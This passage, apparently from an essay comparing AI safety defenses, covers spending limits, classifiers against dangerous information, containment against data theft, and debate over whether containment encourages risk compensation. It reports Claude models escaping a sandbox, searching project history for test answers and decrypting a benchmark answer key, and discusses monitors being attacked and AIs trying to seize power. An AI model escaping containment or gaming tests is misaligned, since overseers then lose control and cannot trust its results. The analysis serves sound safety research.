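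A limit on total loss becomes more useful as the number of attempts grows. An agent that can spend at most $1,000 a day can't lose more than that in a day, whether attackers make ten thousand attempts or ten million. Attackers who learn from their failures may also succeed more often, but this doesn't raise the spending limit. Without such a limit, more attempts alone don't favor either defense, because ten times as many would multiply the expected loss by ten in both cases.

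### Matching defenses to harms

| Harm | Training and classifiers | Limits outside the model | A predictor without goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information given to a user | The main defense | Can restrict who uses the model | Could withhold answers, but the safety proof excludes misuse |
| Data theft through an agent | Makes theft rarer | The main defense | Could screen the agent's actions |
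| A model pursuing its own aims | Makes attempts rarer | Reduces what an attempt can achieve | Meant to remove the cause |

Developers have to stop dangerous information before it reaches the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* argues that a prompt filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt if it is less powerful than the model it protects. Anthropic's newest classifiers may partly avoid this problem, because they also check answers and use the main model's computations. More work on such classifiers, and on deciding who gets access to the most capable models, should therefore do more to prevent harm from dangerous information than better sandboxes would.

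For data theft, the priorities are reversed, and containment comes first. Credentials kept out of a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. Training still helps, because an agent has to read and send some data to be useful, and no rule will anticipate every misuse of those permissions. But Anthropic's phishing exercise suggests that training has little effect when the request looks legitimate. Verifiable policies and better tracking of where information goes would address that case directly.

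Defending against a model that pursues its own aims requires both hardening and containment. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Tighter limits would have prevented much of this, for instance by keeping the answers out of the models' reach.

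Limits prevent much less harm when the model's job is to make decisions. An agent that manages a company's purchasing needs permission to pay suppliers, and that permission covers good and bad suppliers alike. A monitor can block payments to unlisted accounts, but it can't make the agent choose well among the listed ones. As companies hand over more decisions, more of the possible harm will come through permissions that agents legitimately have. This strengthens the case for keeping alignment research central, even if containment works as intended.

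### Practices worth copying

Some lessons from software apply whichever defense a developer prefers. Developers should attack a defense with full knowledge of how it works before they publish its success rate. Ten detectors of adversarial images looked effective until Carlini and Wagner attacked them this way. Developers should also report how many attempts the attackers had, because the success rate means little without that number.

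Companies should publish their failures in enough detail for others to learn from. Chromium's designers could not have estimated how many attacks their sandbox would contain without the 129 vulnerabilities that other browser makers had disclosed and patched. Anthropic's article on containment is a good example for AI because it describes failures in the company's own products and explains the repairs.

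The code that enforces limits should be small, as the Air Force's panel recommended in 1972 after looking at operating systems too large for anyone to check. AI-written proofs make verifying such code more realistic. Proxies and policy interpreters would be good places to start because they control which requests get through.

Researchers should also try to reduce how much defenses degrade performance. In 2013, memory protections that slowed programs by more than about 10% mostly went unused, however strong they were. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring how much performance a safer design loses under conditions close to real use, then improving the design to reduce that loss. CaMeL is an obvious candidate because its protection is excellent, but it has completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent in several tests.

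Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that techniques that sacrifice little usefulness matter most when a developer will give up only a limited amount of it, because they provide more safety within that limit. But companies also act under pressure from regulators, staff and the public, and then they favor measures these groups can understand and verify. Redwood considers AI control easier for outsiders to evaluate than alignment, which is a practical argument for working on control. A commenter on the article warns that many monitors and control techniques can be attacked, so models that are better at hacking could erase much of the benefit of the ones that sacrifice little usefulness.

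### Could containment make deployment riskier?

Anthropic's own article contains some of the best support for the case against moving effort toward containment. Anthropic writes that with a tight boundary "you can relax oversight", and that a company can deploy an agent far more broadly if the agent can read a database but not change it. Both are sensible engineering decisions, but they also show how developers can use a gain in safety to justify giving agents more freedom.

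Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* begins with Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, then applies the idea to an AI company. Let *C* be the capability of the AI that the company deploys and *S* the amount of safety work. In the basic model, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is *e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup>. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the AI. It therefore chooses *C* to maximize

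*e*<sup>−*C*/*S*</sup> (*C* + *k*).

The company's best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, if *S* is greater than *k*. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the company chooses a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of surviving. If outside researchers double the safety work to 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and its chance of surviving falls to 47%. The extra safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the company acts rationally by its own standards.

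*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) makes a starker argument, using the analogy of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up. Likewise, if a disastrous AI failure is certain and gets worse as systems become more powerful, a safety measure that only postpones it does harm.

Containment could also suppress useful warnings. Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025) compares containment to a dam that holds back small floods but not the largest ones. People build near the river because it seems safe, so a large flood does more damage. Kulveit thinks society would stop most early AI systems that tried to seize power, and the resulting scare would lead to serious action. If a company's safeguards stop the attempt first, the public may get only a vague statement that the safety systems worked.

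These arguments have weaknesses. The climber's story assumes she will certainly fall, and chalk is a better analogy for hardening than for containment. Containment is more like a rope, which limits the damage from a fall, though a rope that holds only for short falls would encourage the same mistake. A commenter on Kulveit's post replies that a capable AI would probably avoid conspicuous damage until it had a good chance of success, so leaving it unconfined would produce few useful warnings. Without safeguards, the company might not notice the attempt at all. Kulveit's doubt that anyone outside the company would hear of it is more persuasive, and is a strong reason to require companies to publish their failures.

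Risk compensation applies to training too. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable and may therefore make companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Risk compensation is a reason for caution about any safety improvement, but it gives little reason to prefer hardening to containment.

The size of the risk compensation effect is unknown. A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that developers are not holding back much for safety now. If so, a safer system gives them little reason to go faster. Compensation also shrinks when people have little to gain from taking more risk. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers gain little from a plane that flies recklessly. AI companies may still have a lot to gain from taking more risk, and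 *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* warns that competition often makes compensation worse.

Relaxing one protection after adding another can still be reasonable. Google did this when Site Isolation made Chrome's earlier defenses against Spectre unnecessary. Developers of AI agents can likewise check whether a new protection makes an old one unnecessary before relaxing it. For example, a sandbox without network access can replace many of the approval requests for commands that run inside it. If the agent is also logged into the user's email, its actions there still need approval because the sandbox doesn't control them.
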